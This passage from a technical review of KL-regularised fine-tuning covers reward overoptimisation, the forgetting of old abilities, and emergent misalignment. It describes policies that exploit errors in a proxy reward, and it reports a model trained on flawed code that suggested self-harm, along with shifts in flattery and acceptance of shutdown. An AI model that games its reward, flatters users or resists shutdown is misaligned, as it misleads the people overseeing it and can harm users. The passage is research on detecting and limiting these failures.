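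This does not increase the true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity returns to its value under the reference policy as the KL goes to zero. Such a policy would look almost perfect on a plot of proxy reward against KL, but a plot of gold reward or human ratings would show no improvement. The proxy reward might also be hard to measure, because if one response in 10,000 earns the whole gain, a sample of 1,000 usually contains no such response.

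This is probably not what usually happens today. These policies are only one family among many that score well, and Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that training with a fixed penalty weight would increase both the reward and the KL. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed value. A bounded or light-tailed reward also rules out the construction. But clipping a reward can cause harm if real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading program trained with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

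Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. They then used an automated search to find token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and a mean reward only about 0.02 higher, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests measured the whole reward, not its error. The results make heavy tails in these models less likely but don't rule them out.

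However, light tails alone do not guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent, and the utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty weight falls to zero. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the utility. For example, if the proxy makes large errors on mediocre responses and none on excellent ones, selecting for an extreme proxy reward mostly returns mediocre responses whose scores are far too high.

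### Evidence from 2025

Aminian and colleagues give an upper bound on the regret of best-of-n with an imperfect proxy, where regret is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the policy in use. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks to zero as n grows. The second, which drawing more responses can't reduce, is the proxy's largest error on any response, multiplied by a factor that increases when the best responses are rare under the reference policy. The bound is loose. For example, if the responses that score highest on the proxy and on the true reward each have a probability of one in 10,000, the factor is 200, and the bound is informative only if the proxy's error is always below 0.5% of the maximum reward.

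Their experiment is more informative. They generated responses to prompts from a safety dataset with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and used a language model to judge the responses' true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell when n was large. Soft best-of-n, which chooses partly at random, reduced the loss. Best-of-n can therefore be near the top of the proxy-reward curve and still lower true quality when the proxy is bad.

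Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for two language models of different sizes. Çağatan and Akgün found a less regular pattern in their paper *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025). They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. Some runs had the usual KL penalty. Others had no reference model and instead used a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the model's responses are.

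Training with the KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate where every run with the entropy bonus overoptimised. At a tenth of that learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model trained without a reference model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at lower learning rates. It overoptimised severely at KL values similar to those where the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models stayed stable.

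Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a workable KL budget depends on the model. They attribute the failures to a difference between the KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts and pulls it back, and the entropy bonus, which increases as the model's responses become less probable. They ran each setting only once, so some of the middle-sized model's odd behaviour may be due to chance. Even so, the results make it unwise to assume that a KL that is safe for one model is safe for another.

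### What a fair comparison has to match

A comparison of two methods must use the same reference model, prompts and reward function for both. The prompts matter even when one method is best-of-n, because adding easy ones would lower the trained model's average KL without changing the value the formula gives for best-of-n. Reward and KL must also be measured on the same policy. For example, Çağatan and Akgün calculated most of their win rates with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Pairing those win rates with a KL measured on randomly sampled responses would combine measurements of two different policies.

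A comparison of two methods has to use the same direction of KL divergence for both. The forward KL of best-of-n can be several times its reverse KL, so mixing directions could reverse their ranking.

A comparison should report KL per complete response for every method, along with the average response length. Gui and colleagues compared methods for training on pairs of responses and found that some reached high win rates only while nearly doubling the average length, a change that hardly showed in the estimated KL. The estimates may still have been right, because if the reference model's response lengths follow an exponential distribution, doubling their mean requires only 0.31 nats. A change that every user would notice can therefore look small on a KL axis.

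Both methods should also use the same estimator, or at least estimators whose errors have a known direction. If one method's KL is estimated exactly and the other's is only bounded from above, the comparison favours the first. Gui and colleagues warn that training against an estimated KL can exploit errors in the estimate, so the final measurement should use new responses and an unbiased estimator. Each point needs error bars for both reward and KL. Since both methods answer the same prompts, the differences between them should be computed prompt by prompt.

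Trying more settings for one method also raises its best point by luck alone. Amini and colleagues avoided this advantage in their comparison of gradient estimators by giving each method 18 runs. Points chosen for their high reward should still be remeasured on new prompts.

The objective, reward minus β D^μ, cannot replace the curve, because two methods can have the same value at different points, one with more reward and the other with less divergence. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared their training method with PPO on summarisation and dialogue. The two methods did about equally well on the objective, but a language model acting as judge consistently preferred the responses from theirs.

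Neither reward nor KL measures how much computation a method uses. Best-of-1,000 has a modest KL of at most 5.9 nats, but it generates 1,000 responses for every one it returns, while a trained model generates only one. Gui and colleagues therefore trained a model to imitate best-of-n, so that the extra computation happens once, during training, instead of for every answer. The KL of such a model has to be measured from its own responses, because the best-of-n formula doesn't apply to it.

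## Judging whether abilities and safe behaviour were kept

A model that earns a high reward at a modest divergence may still have lost abilities or safe behaviour that the reward did not cover. Fine-tuning for one task often makes a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and it can also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. Nobody can test every old ability, and a small D^μ does not guarantee that the reference model's behaviour has survived.

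That inference is sound only for the prompts in μ. If D(x) is small for a prompt x, the model answers x much as before. But μ usually consists of prompts from the new task, and the abilities at risk are tested by other prompts. We need experiments to find out whether drift on the new task predicts losses elsewhere.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task

In some experiments it does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written answers with reinforcement learning by GRPO or a similar algorithm, and used no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six benchmarks covering everyday reasoning, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming,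 and tested the robot-control model on opening and closing drawers.

Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings. As accuracy on the new task rose, the reinforcement-learning models' old scores barely changed, while those of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) models fell considerably, most steeply in mathematics.

To find out what predicts the loss, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task that was cheap enough for hundreds of runs. A small network learned to label pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. For the digits, only parity counted, so any even label was correct for an even digit. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each candidate predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

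| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the digits | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the digits | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in its internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, the same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

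The toy task also shows why the two training methods move a model by different amounts. In pretraining, the network was trained on labels drawn evenly from the five digits of the right parity, so it should give each correct label a probability of about 0.2. One version of SFT then taught it to label every even digit "0". A network that fully learns this has a reverse KL of log 5, or 1.61 nats, although it is no more accurate than before. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct label, so it does not push the network to stop using the other four.

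If KL is what matters, SFT should cause less forgetting when its labels are closer in KL to the pretrained network's own distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with an "oracle" that drew labels from the always-correct distribution closest to the pretrained network's. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. These are the strongest results in the paper because they change the target distribution while keeping the training method the same. But they come from the toy task, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

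They offer an explanation for the smaller shift under reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own responses. They prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the reference model among those that are always correct. Sampling from the reference model until a response is correct gives the same policy. The proof requires the family of policies to have a geometric structure that neural networks generally lack.

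### Weaker correlations in other studies

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but KL predicted the amount of forgetting much less well in their data. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, and measured the average drop on tasks they had not trained for, including two sets of safety prompts. For two small models, they estimated the forward KL on 100 examples from the new task. Across 18 trained models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only 27% of the variation in forgetting.

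Much of that correlation comes from the difference between the two kinds of training. For each starting model and task, the GRPO model had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop. Among the 12 SFT models, the correlation calculated from the published values is only 0.37, which is too low to distinguish from zero with so few models. Six of the 12 were trained on the starting model's own correct answers and six on a larger model's answers. In four of the six pairs that differ only in the source of these answers, the model with the larger KL forgot less.

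Comparing KL across tasks is even less reliable. The Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO had a KL of 70.6 nats and no loss on other tasks, while one Qwen model trained on general knowledge had a KL of 3.0 nats and lost 14 percentage points. The Countdown values reach 1,255 nats, so they are probably totals over whole responses, which long solutions would inflate.

Padmanabhan and colleagues got a still less favourable result when they taught models new facts from documents. They correlated the per-token KL on the training documents with the decline in instruction following and in mathematics. On synthetic news, the four correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, the lowest at −0.55. But each correlation is based on only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level.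 These results do not confirm the pattern in *RL's Razor*, but they are too uncertain to refute it.

The three studies did not measure the same thing:

| Study | Contexts come from | Averaged over | Relation to forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Reference policy (forward KL) | New-task prompts | R² of 0.96 (toy) and 0.71 (language models) |
| Chen and colleagues | Reference policy (forward KL) | 100 new-task examples, apparently per response | Correlation of 0.52 |
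| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Training documents | Tokens | Correlations from −0.55 to 0.54 |

None of them is D^μ, which is a reverse KL per response. The direction of the KL hardly mattered in the toy task, where a response is a single label out of ten, but over long texts the two directions can give different results, as they did in the *ARMOR* experiments. A KL computed along fixed documents is in neither direction for the model's responses, because neither model wrote the contexts, and it can miss a change that appears only when the model generates its own text.

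Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning did the most harm to instruction following, mathematics and coding, the skills that post-training had improved most. Across benchmarks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.56 to 0.98, depending on the model. Fine-tuning thus seemed to push the models back towards their pretrained versions. Safety training is also part of post-training, so it may be equally fragile, although this study did not test safety.

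### What a small divergence on old prompts guarantees

A guarantee requires prompts from the old task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove one. Let π_ref be the model just after it learned the old task, π the model after later training, and A the average score on the old task. Write F for the forward KL averaged over the old task's prompts:

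F = E_{x∼μ_old} KL(π_ref(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

|A(π_ref) − A(π)| ≤ B √(F/2)

B is the largest possible difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, which is 1 for accuracy. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, as in the earlier bound on the change in an average score. By the token chain rule, F equals H times the mean KL per token, where H is the maximum response length and the contexts come from the old model's responses.

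The bound holds however the model was trained, provided that scores have a limited range and the prompts represent the old task. It also holds if D^μ, measured on the old prompts, replaces F.

The bound rules out a loss of more than 5 percentage points only if F is at most 0.005 nats per response, which is 0.000005 nats per token for responses of 1,000 tokens. At 2 nats per response, it permits a fall from 100% to zero. Most fine-tuned models far exceed these limits, yet many keep their old abilities. This is possible because the bound covers the worst case, in which the whole change goes into making right answers wrong.

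A small KL on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless the two prompt distributions are close. The bound for changing the prompt distribution gives no guarantee for old prompts that the new task never includes. The results in *RL's Razor* must therefore come from how networks share weights between tasks, and the strength of that link can vary between pairs of tasks.

A large KL does not always mean lost abilities, even when it is measured on the right prompts. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions by SFT and then trained the result further by reinforcement learning. On prompts from old tasks, the reinforcement-learning model had a larger forward KL from the original model than the SFT model did, but it had kept more of its old abilities. It also used more of the attention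 heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model had relied on for science questions. The study covers only one model, and its reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so it is not a clean comparison of the two methods. Still, the later training seems to have moved the model further from the original while restoring some of what SFT had damaged.

### Penalising drift on the new task

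If drift on the new task causes forgetting, a KL penalty on the new task's prompts should reduce forgetting. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues found that adding a penalty with a weight of 0.05 made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. They conclude that reinforcement learning forgets less mainly because it trains on the model's own responses.

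Luo and colleagues tested the penalty on models that read both images and text. The models learned five tasks one after another: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the average accuracy just after training on each task and at the end of the whole sequence:

| Model and training | After each task | At the end | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
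| Qwen3-VL-4B, GRPO without penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO without penalty | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention, but their figures are slightly more favourable to it. With the penalty, accuracy fell about 40% less at both model sizes, and the larger model also finished with higher accuracy. The smaller model finished lower because it had learned seven points less to begin with, which also left it with less to forget.

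The same experiments show that reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve old abilities. On 11 outside benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.5% before training on the five tasks, 53.1% after GRPO without a penalty and 44.9% after SFT. Luo and colleagues reduced the damage by penalizing changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, a method that requires no old data. After the last task, the model trained this way averaged 67.3% on the five tasks, compared with 55.9% for the best rival method. Its KL on prompts from the earlier tasks was also much lower than with the rival method, which is consistent with their argument.

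For SFT, the results of Padmanabhan and colleagues are mixed. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned the synthetic news, a KL penalty reduced the drop in its mathematics score from 13.4 to 1.1 points, but also lowered its accuracy on the new facts from 44.6% to 37.4%. When Llama 3.1 8B learned the same news, the penalty did not help preserve instruction following. The score fell from 85.3% to 64.9% with the penalty and to 68.1% without it.

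### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one case, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws suggested self-harm in answer to everyday questions. Emergent misalignment worries companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data may look harmless.

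Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as a defence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful code or on harmful legal, medical or security advice. They added 0.1 times the KL from the original model, computed on the same training examples. Another language model then judged the answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

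| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | In domain, no penalty | In domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

Although the penalty acted only on the narrow training examples, it removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment, so limiting drift on the new task protected behaviour elsewhere in this case. It also reduced what the model learned in the training domain by 31% to 62%. Slower learning probably doesn't fully explain this protection, because the medical model kept more than two thirds of its in-domain misalignment but less than a tenth of its general misalignment.

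Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty interferes with learning harmless tasks. One task was algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38% on the three swapped versions. With the KL penalty, the model learned none of them. The penalty did no harm on ordinary algebra or on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy on the Faroese questions was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. When a 3-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with it.

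These results suggest that the penalty does the most harm when the new task contradicts what the model already does. Faroese was new to the model, but the swapped operators required it to give answers it had learned to treat as wrong. Learning such a task unavoidably produces a large divergence, so a provider that penalised divergence by default would serve some honest customers poorly.

Kaczér and colleagues got better results by mixing in 5% ordinary instruction data. They chose examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. This cut broad misalignment by 94% on average and left in-domain learning and the swapped algebra intact. They also cite evidence that the KL defence is fragile, because a little further training without the penalty lets the misalignment spread.

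### Drift in many kinds of behaviour at once

Harmless training data can change alignment too. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four open models on mathematics or programming and tested 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery of the user, bias and willingness to accept shutdown. On average, SFT moved the scores up or down by 5.0 percentage points, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.5.

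For two of the models, they repeated SFT with KL penalties of different strengths. They compared 112 detailed scores with those of the original models and used a margin of 5 points to classify each as shifted, equivalent or undecided:

| Penalty weight | Mean absolute change (points) | Shifted | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
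| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in the experiments of Kaczér and colleagues, but it reduced the average change here by only a fifth. Even a weight of 0.5 left about half of the change. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so a weight that worked in one setting may not work in another.

Averaged over the two training tasks, SFT improved 28 of 60 scores and worsened 30. Elcock and colleagues found that the penalty could undo improvements as well as damage, because it pulls the model towards the original whatever the direction of the change.

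KL divergence cannot distinguish a model that has become safer from one that has become less safe. If the original model refuses a dangerous request half of the time, a model that refuses it 90% of the time and one that refuses it 10% of the time both have a divergence of 0.368 nats on that prompt, provided their responses are otherwise unchanged. A high divergence on safety prompts is therefore a reason to run safety tests, but it does not predict their results. Consistent with this, the models with the largest divergences in Kini and colleagues' measurements tended to be less trustworthy, but there were clear exceptions.

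A low divergence across a broad sample of old tasks and safety prompts is good evidence that the model's usual behaviour on such prompts has changed little. Rare failures still need their own tests, because they can become much more common even when the divergence is very small.
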